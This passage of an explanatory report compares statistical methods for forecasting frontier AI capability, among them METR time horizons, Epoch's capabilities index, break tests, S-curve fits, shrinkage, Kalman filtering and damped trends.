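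Splicing assumes that the old and new series grow at the same rate, and METR's change of task suite in January 2026 does not fit that assumption well. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven models that had time horizons on both suites. On a log scale, the new horizons rose 1.206 times as fast as the old ones (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). Growth of 8 times a year on the old suite would therefore correspond to 8^1.206, or about 12 times a year, on the new one, with a range of 8.4 to 18 across the confidence interval.

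That slope is uncertain because it rests on seven models and because Costa's method treats the old horizons as exact, which tends to make an estimated slope too low. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance in the runs, and only in small part to new evaluation software.

Splicing percentage scores also requires a choice of scale. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 in percentage points but 0.98 in log-odds. In log-odds, MMLU-Pro scores look like MMLU scores with a constant subtracted. But MMLU-Pro also has different questions and more answer options, so a slope near 1 doesn't prove that the two tests measure the same ability.

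### Training towards the test

AI developers can train their models for the benchmarks that their customers and investors follow, whereas a bakery that sells more bread adds to GDP without trying to. Economists know a related problem as Goodhart's law, which is that a statistical relationship tends to break down when people start using it as a target.

The United Nations manual advises against estimating part of GDP from an indicator that is only correlated with it, because such correlations tend to be unstable. A benchmark has the same weakness if training improves the tested tasks more than other work. Scores then overstate growth in general capability, even if every score is accurate.

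METR compared horizons with and without its public tasks, which provides some evidence on whether developers trained on those tasks. The published listings include a request not to do so. If many developers had trained on them anyway, recent models should generally do noticeably worse when the public tasks are excluded, but only Opus 4.6 had a much lower 50% horizon.

Developers can also train on similar tasks, and comparing results on public and private tasks would not reveal this. The public machine-learning problems that raised Opus 4.6's horizon involve optimising something, such as a program's speed. METR notes that the model is good at such tasks in general. The skill is real, but a suite with many of these tasks would give it more weight than it has in most jobs.

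An index of many benchmarks reduces the influence of any single test. It gives less protection if developers train for features that most of the tests share, such as clear instructions and automatic marking. Benchmark makers may also depend on the companies whose models they test. For example, Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI supports the FrontierMath project.

### Few independent measurements

Statisticians can calculate GDP from what businesses produce, from what buyers spend or from the incomes people earn. In principle all three methods give the same total, so a discrepancy indicates an error. The United Nations manual recommends using at least two of them.

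The ECI provides a partial check of this kind on METR's horizons. Opus 4.6 doubled METR's record but set no record on the ECI, where it scored 155.0. GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released the same day, scored 156.2. Opus 4.6 was 1.7 points ahead of GPT-5.2, which is equivalent to a gain of 11 points a year, below the index's trend of 14. This comparison is noisy too, since the two models' 90% intervals overlap, but it adds no support for a sudden acceleration.

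Costa's audit shows how rarely such checks are possible. In August 2026 he assembled a record of 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 events, such as releases, results and corrections. He had wanted to forecast capability from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, but only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR horizon.

Open-weight and closed models are missing different data. All 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had compute estimates but no METR horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 26 had a horizon, but 19 lacked a compute estimate, including every closed model released in 2026. A trend fitted to the seven models with both values therefore excludes the newest models, which matter most for a forecast.

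Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record, or 73%, came from METR. By a standard measure, the record is as concentrated as if it had 1.85 equally large sources. Errors that all METR's results share don't average out when METR tests more models.

The 73% is weaker evidence about AI evaluation in general, because Costa chose systems partly for an analysis built around METR's horizons, and he stresses that his sample is not a census. His count also appears to include both the 50% and the 80% horizon of each of the 26 models, although each model's two horizons come from the same fitted curve. Counting each model once would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45 results, or 58%.

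### What carries over

The economists' distinction between trend and irregular component applies to AI despite these differences, because it doesn't depend on a calendar or on seasons. But the irregular component of a frontier series also includes release timing and the record-holder's luck, so an analyst should look at scores just below the record as well as the records themselves.

Analysts who keep vintages, saving each published score with its date, task version and harness, can later separate a change in the models from a change in the test. Epoch makes such comparisons possible for FrontierMath by keeping the first version available alongside the second.

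When a benchmark changes, evaluators can run old models on the new version, chosen to cover the whole range of scores. Seven models were too few to link METR's suites precisely. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference in slope would take about 31 models if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Choosing models with more widely spread scores would reduce that number.

The United Nations manual recommends that statistical offices study their past revisions every few years. If first estimates are consistently too high or too low, the method probably has a bias, and if they are often far off in both directions, the early data are too poor. METR's published revisions allow a small version of this exercise. The new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, equivalent to 2.5 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The March correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6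 by 17%, or about one month of progress. Two revisions are too few to reveal a bias, but these are large enough to change a growth rate measured over two or three months.

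## Can a short record tell steady growth from acceleration or slowdown?

Most of the calculations so far assume steady growth, but growth could also be speeding up or levelling off. All three patterns often fit a short, noisy record about equally well, but they lead to very different forecasts.

### Three curves through the same points

Suppose the best AI models had a time horizon of 7.5 minutes two years ago, one hour a year ago and eight hours today. Let h be the horizon in hours and t the time in years from today. Each of these curves passes through the three points or close to them:

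Exponential: h = 8 · 2^(3t)

Faster than exponential: h = 8 · 2^(3t + ½(t + 1)² − 1/6)

S-curve: h = 20 / (1 + 1.86 · e^(−2.22t))

The exponential doubles every four months. On the faster-than-exponential curve, the doubling time shrinks from six months at the start of the record to three months today. The S-curve grows almost exponentially at first and levels off at 20 hours.

| Date | Exponential | Faster than exponential | S-curve |
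|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 7.5 minutes | 9.4 minutes | 7.6 minutes |
| One year ago | 60 minutes | 53 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Today | 8 hours | 10 hours | 7 hours |
| In one year | 64 hours | 228 hours | 17 hours |
| In two years | 512 hours | 10,300 hours | 20 hours |

At the three past dates, the curves differ by a factor of at most 1.44, about the size of METR's measurement error for a single recent model. Two years ahead, the highest forecast is more than 500 times the lowest.

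The effect of a bend grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the record. The bend shifts the faster-than-exponential curve by at most a third of a doubling within the record, but by 4.3 doublings two years after the record ends. A bend of this size is hard to detect from the data. If an analyst fits such a curve to 16 evenly spaced models with a scatter of 0.4, the coefficient of the squared term has a standard error of 0.43, so the value of ½ in the formula is only 1.2 standard errors from zero. If models are released at a constant rate, halving the window multiplies the standard error of the bend by about 5.7, compared with 2.8 for the slope.

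The ceiling of an S-curve is even harder to estimate early on. While the horizon is far below the ceiling K, the curve is close to K · e^(r(t − t₀)), where r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the turning point, when the horizon gains the most hours per year. Doubling K and moving t₀ later by 0.69/r gives the same early values, so early data cannot show which ceiling is right. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that projections of total cases in the Brazilian Zika outbreaks of 2015–16 stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

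### Testing for a break

Instead of a smooth bend, a series may have a structural break, a date at which its level or growth rate changes. The basic test compares one straight line through the whole series with two separate lines, one on each side of the date. Two lines always fit at least as well, because the analyst can adjust four numbers instead of two, so the improvement has to be larger than chance would produce. Let SSE₁ be the sum of squared distances from the single line, SSE₂ the sum for the two lines, and n the number of points. The test statistic is:

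W = (SSE₁ − SSE₂) / (SSE₂ / (n − 4))

The part after the first division sign estimates the variance of the scatter. If growth never changed and the analyst chose the date before seeing the data, W exceeds 6 in about 5% of large samples.

Another common method is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for every number the analyst can adjust:

BIC = n · ln(SSE / n) + p · ln(n)

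Here p is the number of adjustable parameters, and we prefer the curve with the lowest BIC. With 16 points, each parameter adds ln(16), or 2.8, to the BIC. Two extra parameters are therefore worth including only if they reduce the squared error by at least 29%.

Analysts usually don't know the date of a possible break, so they try many dates and keep the largest W. This search can easily produce a high value by chance, so it requires the higher thresholds given in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003). For a test of two parameters at the 5% level, the threshold is 5.97 for one fixed date and 11.72 for a search through the middle 70% of the data. At a fixed date, W would exceed 11.72 by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

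The search leaves out the first and last 15% of the data because a line fitted to so few points is unreliable. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, warns that the test therefore has little power to detect a break near the end of the record, the period that matters most for forecasting. In a three-year record with evenly spaced releases, the search leaves out the last five months.

The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended these methods to several breaks and, as Hansen explains, found an efficient way to compute them. AI series are usually too short for this to help. Three breaks in a series of 18 models would leave four or five models to fit each line.

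Epoch AI's data on its capabilities index (ECI) are enough to try the single-break test. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, 18 models set a record. A single line through them has a squared error of 166.7. Two lines, split just before o1-mini, the first reasoning model to set a record, have a squared error of 19.3:

W = (166.7 − 19.3) / (19.3 / 14) = 107

This is nine times the stricter threshold, so the evidence for a change in 2024 is strong.

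The same test can check for a second acceleration among the 13 reasoning models. The best split comes just after GPT-5 in August 2025, where the slope rises from 14.0 to 18.3 points a year. W is 7.6, which is above the threshold for a date fixed in advance but well below the threshold for a date found by searching. BIC narrowly favours two lines, with a gain of 7.9 against a penalty of 7.7 that counts the date as an extra parameter. But the later line starts 1.7 points below where the earlier one would have been by then, so the split looks more like chance than a change in the trend.

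Even Andrews's thresholds are too lenient for a series of only 18 models. They assume a large sample and explanatory variables without a trend, whereas release dates only increase. The thresholds can be too lenient even with much more data. Hansen tested a seven-parameter forecasting model of US GDP on about 200 quarters of data. By Andrews's thresholds, a test statistic as large as Hansen's had a 0.8% chance of occurring without a break. Hansen then simulated many series without a break, keeping the real explanatory variables, and found that the chance was 10.6%.

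Persistent shocks can also make steady growth look as if its rate changed. In a random walk, splitting the series in the middle roughly halves the expected squared error even if the underlying growth rate never changes. With 18 points, this reduction corresponds to a W of about 15, which is above Andrews's threshold but far below 107.

According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic checks its own index for acceleration by splitting the trend at a particular earlier model and dividing the slope after it by the slope before it. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up also compares two periods. Such comparisons also need the stricter threshold if the analyst chooses the dividing line after looking at the chart.

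### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

A break test measures how well lines fit the past. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also measured how well different curves predicted models that came out later. It used four measures of capability:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that Epoch built from several maths benchmarks, including FrontierMath
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks

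Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, t is the time since the first model, y is the index score or the logarithm of the horizon, and the other letters are parameters.

| Curve | Formula or description |
|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line with a single change of slope, whichever has the lower BIC |
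| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c · ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b · e^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

Because y is a logarithm for METR's data, the curve called exponential would mean that the horizon's growth rate itself grows exponentially.

Epoch tested a curve using expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted the curve to the early part of a series, compared the curve's predictions with the later models, then added one model to the early part and repeated the test. For the ECI, the first fit used models up to June 2024. Epoch's main measure was the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) for predictions up to six months ahead.

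Epoch prepared the data in four ways in case the choice of models affected the outcome:

- only models that set a record at release
- all main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- a daily series that rises evenly from one record to the next

The last version keeps a busy release schedule from looking like faster progress.

Accelerating curves predicted better than a single line on the ECI, METR's horizons and the maths index, however Epoch prepared the data. The reasoning split did best across the three measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The single line did best on WeirdML V2.

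WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies have not trained for such restricted conditions, which could explain the steady trend. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test had little power to detect a change.

The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and maths. In both fields a computer can check many answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, where a model is trained by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch warns that progress on tasks without such checks may not have sped up as much. The three results are also not independent, since better performance in programming and maths would raise all of them.

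Epoch describes its method for comparing curves as approximate rather than as a formal statistical test. It removed one model at a time, or a tenth of a daily series, and checked whether another curve then beat the original winner. A curve that did so in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best, so one trial was enough in a series of 20 or fewer models.

The cross-validation also provided less independent evidence than its many steps suggest. The ECI tests covered 22 months, enough for only three full, non-overlapping six-month periods. One event, the arrival of reasoning models, therefore influenced a large share of the results. Epoch also knew about the 2024 acceleration when it chose the curves, including the reasoning split. Cross-validation guards against fitting a curve too closely to noise, but not against including a curve because it fits past data the analyst has already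 seen.

Epoch's study mainly compared acceleration with steady growth and did not test whether progress was approaching a ceiling. None of its eight curves was an S-curve, and only the reasoning split and the piecewise line could show a slowdown. Epoch limited the log-augmented, quadratic, power-law and exponential curves to steady or accelerating growth, and the hyperbolic curve rises to infinity.

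The date of the break is less certain than its existence. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it in April 2024 for the ECI and October 2024 for METR's time horizons. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* cites a fit in which the faster trend began in February or March 2024. OpenAI did not release o1-preview, its first reasoning model, until September 2024, so the arrival of reasoning models does not fully explain the timing. Epoch acknowledges that other changes came at about the same time, including more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer.

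The size of the increase depends on which earlier models an analyst includes. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the rate rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year, using uncertain data back to December 2021. Epoch's September 2026 analysis gives 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. In the test with 18 record-setting models, the earlier rate was only 2.3, because GPT-4 started the series and no model beat it for almost a year. The later rates are similar, but the increase could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold.

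### Four shapes for METR's data

A LessWrong post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reached a less definite result. It estimated ability and its trend together in a single Bayesian model, which updates prior assumptions with data, whereas METR first estimates horizons and then fits a line to them. The post also gave each task its own difficulty, so tasks of equal length could differ in how hard they were for AI.

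The post compared four shapes for the growth of ability:

- a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth of the horizon
- a quadratic curve, which accelerates
- a power law, which could bend up or down
- a saturating curve, which levels off

The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.1). The other shapes have doubling times that change over time.

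The post compared the trend shapes by how well they predicted results left out of the fit, as measured by expected log predictive density. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, which the post treated as a tie. METR has thousands of task results, but they mainly help estimate each model's ability, and the shape of the trend is fitted to only one such estimate per model.

The projected dates varied widely with the shape of the trend, especially for distant thresholds. Some forecasters associate the 125-year threshold with fully automated coding. The post's dates rest on its own horizon estimates, so they are not directly comparable with those calculated from METR's published figures.

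| Shape | Horizon of one month (95% interval) | Horizon of 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
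| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic give dates 10 months apart for the first threshold and 31 months apart for the second. The power-law fit favoured faster-than-exponential growth, but the saturating curve, which almost never reaches either threshold, fitted about as well. Another curve in the post becomes infinite at a finite date. The data hardly changed the prior for that date, so they contained almost no information about it.

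The intervals are too narrow because the analysis treated human completion times as exact, which the post acknowledges. The main analysis also used only METR's enlarged suite, which omits the oldest models. In the comments, a METR researcher noted that the other shapes would probably fit the trend since 2019 poorly. When the older models were then added, the predictive scores still differed by only about 3 points, but the trend had a visible kink that no smooth curve fitted well.

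The post did not test a line with a break, partly because the fits took so long to run, so the tie between the four smooth curves is not evidence against a break in 2024. The best performer in Epoch's study, the reasoning split, has such a break.

### The claim that growth is already levelling off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a slowdown just as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, eight months before their February preprint.

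The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, or a typical miss of about 5 minutes, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Measuring errors in minutes gives the newest models far more weight than the earlier ones. Missing GPT-5's 137-minute horizon by 10% adds about 12 times as much squared error as overestimating GPT-4's 4-minute horizon by a factor of two. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

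They also fitted a model in which capability has two components:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Both components follow S-curves, and the reasoning component applies only to reasoning models. The base component reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the model predicted that the reasoning component would reach its own on 6 June 2026. This model's squared error was 204, again lower than the exponential's 340, but it has six parameters and the exponential has two. As a rough check, the better fit lowers the model's BIC by 7.7, but the four extra parameters raise it by 10.8, so BIC favors the exponential.

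In the theory behind the model, several S-curves can together look like an exponential. Suppose capability is the product of k S-curves that reach their turning points one after another. Each adds about 1 unit to the log growth rate before its turning point and almost nothing well after it. Growth is therefore exponential at first, slows each time a component matures and finally stops. A new technology adds another component and raises the rate again. Ge and colleagues conclude that exponential growth can continue only if such breakthroughs keep coming, and that a curve fitted to past horizons cannot predict them.

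Later models have ruled out the simple S-curve. Such a curve levels off at twice its value at the turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling can't have been much above five hours. METR's later estimates come from the enlarged suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. A similar adjustment would lift the ceiling to about eight hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but its interval of 5 to 66 hours includes eight. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, lies entirely above eight hours.

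The two-component model also predicted too little growth. Until July 2026, its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential, which doubles every seven months. Extending that exponential from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives about three hours in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. The new results therefore count against both the slower exponential and the early plateau.

*Position*, a version of the preprint for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, still claims that the turning point has passed. Its full title states that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially, which the preprint had posed as a question.

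Growth could still level off at a higher ceiling. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* criticises Ge and colleagues for declaring the turning point too early, but accepts that every exponential must eventually flatten. It compares their mistake with official forecasts that repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would stabilise and that growth in solar power would stall.

### From the 2024 break to a forecast

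Epoch and Ge et al. both attribute recent progress mainly to reasoning models. The rise in the growth rate fits Epoch's straight line for reasoning models, but it also fits the early part of a new S-curve. A forecast depends on which pattern continues, and we can't tell that from the break in 2024.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests a rule for forecasters who know nothing about the causes of a trend. It assumes that a trend has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next x years is then x / (T + x). In the essay's version, T is counted from the last change in the trend. If that was in 2024, about two years ago, the chance of another change within two years is 50%. Counting from 2019 instead gives seven years of progress and a 22% chance. The result depends heavily on what counts as the same trend,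 so the disagreement over breaks in the trend affects this rule too.

New releases will provide better evidence. Epoch's September 2026 analysis includes a 90% prediction interval for future record-setting models. If the rate had doubled on 9 June, when the fitted data end, the frontier would have crossed the upper limit in mid-November. If progress had stopped that day, the trend line's level would have fallen below the lower limit in early September. Even changes this large would have taken three to five months to become clear, and smaller ones longer.

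## Which forecasting methods suit a short, noisy series?

A forecaster who cannot wait several months for new releases has to get more out of the existing scores. Statisticians have methods for this, but each one relies on an assumption to make up for how little information a short series contains.

### Giving uncertain scores less weight

An ordinary fitted line treats every score as equally reliable. METR's intervals show that they aren't. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a standard error of 0.66 in the logarithm of its horizon, compared with about 0.37 for Claude Opus 4.5. Weighted least squares gives each score a weight that shrinks as its error grows:

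w_i = 1 / (s_i² + u²)

ĝ = Σ w_i · (t_i − t̄) · y_i / Σ w_i · (t_i − t̄)²

As before, t_i is the release date of model i and y_i is the logarithm of its horizon, but t̄ is now the weighted average date. s_i is the standard error of the measurement, and u is the scatter that would remain if every measurement were perfect, because some models really are better or worse than the trend. Without u, one very precise score could dominate the fit even if that model was unusual.

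If u is 0.3, a score as uncertain as Opus 4.6's gets 43% of the weight of a score as uncertain as Opus 4.5's. In the earlier example of eight models in one year, overestimating the last horizon (12 hours instead of 7 hours 38 minutes) raised the fitted growth from 8-fold to 10.4-fold a year. Weighting that model at 43% lowers the fitted growth to 9.3-fold.

The newest models usually have the widest intervals, so this weighting also makes the line slower to show a real acceleration. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that weighted and unweighted lines gave similar trends in METR's own data.

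Tasks need weights too, because related tasks repeat much of the same information. METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks, which is a compromise between counting it as 16 tasks and as one.

### Resampling tasks and models

METR's bootstrap can also produce an interval for a growth rate. In each round, the analyst draws a random sample of METR's tasks and runs, estimates every model's time horizon from that sample, and fits the trend line again. METR did this 10,000 times for the revised study and got a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days.

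This interval is much narrower than the intervals for single models would suggest, because errors that all models share largely cancel out of the slope. The models' success rates on individual tasks have an average correlation of about 0.7, partly because all models do better on short tasks. After adjusting for task length and each model's ability, the correlation is still 0.38. METR is therefore more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon.

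The analyst has to resample the models to account for chance in which ones the companies released. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software industry, takes 10,000 random samples of METR's frontier models, fits a line to each and reports the middle 90% of the results. Its bands cover variation between models but leave out the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks, while METR's interval does the reverse. To include both, an analyst can resample task families and models in the same round.

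The study also follows METR's rule of omitting models with a horizon above 16 hours. The rule excludes unreliable scores, but it selects models by their results. Near the limit, it drops models that scored too high and keeps equally good ones that scored too low, which makes the fitted growth somewhat too slow.

Resampling models works poorly when there are few of them. In a series of 11, each resample has a 35% chance of leaving out the newest model. In a series of four, some resamples contain the same model four times, so they have no slope. The method also assumes that each model's deviation from the trend is independent, so it underestimates the uncertainty if one model's deviation carries over to later models.

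### Pooling many benchmarks

One benchmark result combines a model's general ability with luck and with its aptitude for that particular test. Pooling reduces the last two by estimating one ability from many tests. Suppose k benchmarks each measure ability with an error of s, and the errors of any two benchmarks have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average is:

SE = s · √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

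If each benchmark's estimate has a standard error of s, averaging ten benchmarks with independent errors reduces it to 0.32s. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.61s, and even an unlimited number of benchmarks would only reduce it to 0.55s. Pooling therefore assumes that the benchmarks have mostly different sources of error.

Ho and colleagues built a capability index that weights tests by how well they fit a common scale, rather than taking a plain average. They excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks to keep the links between tests strong. They estimate that the frontier grows by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That interval converts to time horizons that multiply by 5.3 to 12 each year.

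They extended this line by three years and got a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They converted this forecast to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. These weeks must be 168 hours long, because their formula reproduces both ends of the interval only with that length. The 17 weeks are therefore 2,856 hours, or about 17 of METR's working months. The central figure looks high. By the same formula, three years of growth at 0.55 a year from GPT-5's score gives a horizon of 8 weeks, and a score of 4.4 gives 11. A horizon of 17 weeks would require a score of about 4.5.

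The ends of the interval come from adding three years of growth, at 0.45 or 0.67 units per year, to GPT-5's score. The interval doesn't include error in that score or in the conversion formula, although the formula is approximate and the forecast applies it far beyond the horizons used to fit it.

Ho and colleagues warn that slower growth in computing power could reduce the rate, and that AI systems that help with AI research could raise it. A line fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year. When Ho and colleagues added the sparse results from before 2023, the rate fell to 0.42 units a year (0.37 to 0.46), and the three-year forecast dropped from 4.5 to 3.8, which corresponds to a factor of 13 in the time horizon.

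By comparison, the choice of benchmarks had little effect on the rate. Across 100 refits that each dropped random benchmarks, the median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The index is partly arbitrary, since splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. It also reduces each model to one number, which hides the fact that Claude models do better than predicted on programming and worse on a test of recognising places from images.

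Evaluators can also pool data across models within a single benchmark. METR fits a separate slope β for each model, but Nguyen and Fithian found that one slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen task families better on 11 of their 12 measures. A shared slope cannot capture real differences in slope between models, but it is less sensitive to a few odd results.

### Pulling a recent rate towards the long-run rate

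In its early work, METR had only a short window of data. Nine models from 2023 and 2024 gave a doubling time of about six months with a very wide error range, and the 2024 models alone gave about three months. METR then wrote 66 tasks that take people less than a minute, so that it could test models as weak as GPT-2 and start the series in 2019.

That longer record can steady a recent estimate through shrinkage, which means averaging the recent rate with the long-run one:

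g = w · g_recent + (1 − w) · g_long

The weight w depends on two kinds of uncertainty. The recent rate has a standard error of s. The long-run rate has little measurement error, but growth varies from one period to another, so it differs from the current true rate by a typical amount b. If the two errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average is w²s² + (1 − w)²b². Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives ws² = (1 − w)b², and therefore:

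w = b² / (b² + s²)

A precise recent estimate gets most of the weight, and a noisy one moves the forecast little.

METR's January 2026 figures can illustrate the calculation. A doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019 is a log growth rate of 1.29 a year, and 88.6 days since 2024 is 2.86. Suppose the recent rate has a standard error of 0.6 and the spread between periods is 0.5. METR published neither number. Then:

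w = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.36) = 0.41

g = 0.41 × 2.86 + 0.59 × 1.29 = 1.93

The result is a doubling time of about 131 days, or growth of 6.9 times a year. The standard error is s · √w, or 0.38, which gives a 95% range from 94 to 215 days. METR's doubling time since 2023 is coincidentally also 131 days.

The spread between periods is the weak point, because a record with one clear change of rate says little about how much rates usually vary. The forecaster has to judge it or borrow it from other technologies, and the answer depends heavily on it:

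| Assumed spread between periods | Weight of the recent rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 167 days |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 131 days |
| 1 | 0.74 | 104 days |

The illustration also counts the models of 2024 and 2025 twice, because the rate since 2019, which it uses as the prior, already includes them. A proper prior is the estimate a forecaster would have made before seeing the recent data. As a rough correction, suppose the long-run rate is a simple average over seven years and growth in the last two was at the recent rate. The log growth rate for the first five years is then only 0.66, and the same weight of 0.41 gives a doubling time of about 162 days.

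With this corrected prior, the two rates differ by 2.2. Errors of 0.5 and 0.6 combine to 0.78, so a gap that large would be very unusual if the assumptions were right. More likely, growth changed in 2024, as the break test on Epoch's index suggests. The spread between periods would then be larger than 0.5, and the old rate should get less weight.

Both rates must also come from the same task suite, because log horizons rose about 1.2 times as fast on METR's enlarged suite as on the original one. When Costa left out each of his seven models in turn, this ratio stayed between 1.13 and 1.28.

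### Letting the growth rate change

Shrinkage treats the past as two periods. A state-space model lets growth change a little at every step, and it separates the true state of the series from the noisy scores. Its standard form for a growing series is the local linear trend:

Score: y_t = μ_t + ε_t

Level: μ_t = μ_(t−1) + g_(t−1) + η_t

Growth: g_t = g_(t−1) + ζ_t

Here μ is the true log horizon and g is its growth per step. The term ε represents noise that affects a single score, such as a lucky test run. The term η represents a one-time change that carries over to all later models, such as a gain from a better training method, and ζ represents a lasting change in the pace of research. If η and ζ are always zero, the model is a straight line with independent errors.

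When a new score arrives, the Kalman filter, the usual method of estimation, compares it with the forecast. If the difference is e, the filter raises its estimate of the level by α · e and its estimate of growth by β · e. These gains depend on how large the typical ζ is relative to the typical ε. If there are no level shocks, the gains eventually settle at values that satisfy:

β = α² / (2 − α) and (σ_ζ / σ_ε)² = β² / (1 − α)

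β is close to zero when growth is stable and scores are noisy, so one surprising score hardly changes the estimated rate. β is large when growth changes often and scores are precise.

Suppose a new frontier model comes out every quarter, scores have a one-off error of 0.4, and estimated growth is eightfold a year. The next model scores 50% above the forecast. The table shows the new growth estimate under three assumptions about how much the yearly log growth rate typically changes within a year.

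| Typical change in the log growth rate over a year | Gain β | New estimate of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 8.4 times a year |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 9.7 times a year |
| 2 | 0.35 | 14 times a year |

If the previous score was exactly on trend, annualising the last step alone would give growth of 41 times a year. None of the three assumptions gives an estimate near that figure, because the filter also uses the older scores.

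The model also suits AI series because it needs no fixed window, since old scores lose influence gradually. It can handle uneven gaps between releases by letting the random changes grow with the time elapsed, and it can give each score its own error. But it requires estimating three variances, and a frontier series may have only 11 scores. In short series the estimated variance of ζ is often exactly zero, even when growth changes, so it is safer to report the result for several values of this variance, as in the table.

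Methods that respond quickly to change also raise more false alarms. Ho and colleagues tested this with a different method, fitting a line with one change of slope to simulated benchmark data. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. But when the simulated growth rate never changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

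### Damping the trend

The local linear trend assumes that growth is as likely to rise as to fall. A damped trend assumes that it will fade. The forecast h steps ahead is:

ŷ_(T+h) = μ_T + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) · g_T

The damping factor φ lies between 0 and 1. Each step adds φ times as much as the one before, and the total added cannot exceed φ / (1 − φ) times the current growth per step. With φ = 1, the forecast is a straight line.

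The next table starts from a 12-hour horizon that grows 8 times a year and applies the damping once a quarter.

| φ per quarter | In one year | In two years | Eventual ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 hours | 768 hours | None |
| 0.95 | 75 hours | 333 hours | 234,000 hours |
| 0.9 | 60 hours | 172 hours | 1,290 hours |
| 0.8 | 41 hours | 68 hours | 96 hours |

Damping has a good record in the forecasting competitions that the researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised since the early 1980s, in which entrants forecast values that the organisers hold back. The M3 competition of 2000 used 3,003 series and the M4 competition of 2018 used 100,000, mostly business, economic, financial and population figures. In both, trend forecasts were more accurate on average with damping than without it. Straight-line forecasts too often continued a temporary rise or fall.

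The competitions' result in favor of damped trends does not transfer directly to AI. The competitions mostly extended straight lines in ordinary units, which add a fixed amount each period, whereas a straight line through log horizons multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. The result is also an average over thousands of series, many of them limited by factors such as market size, so it is of little use for predicting a single unusual series. AI capability growth sped up in 2024, and a damped forecast made beforehand would have had a larger error than a straight-line forecast.

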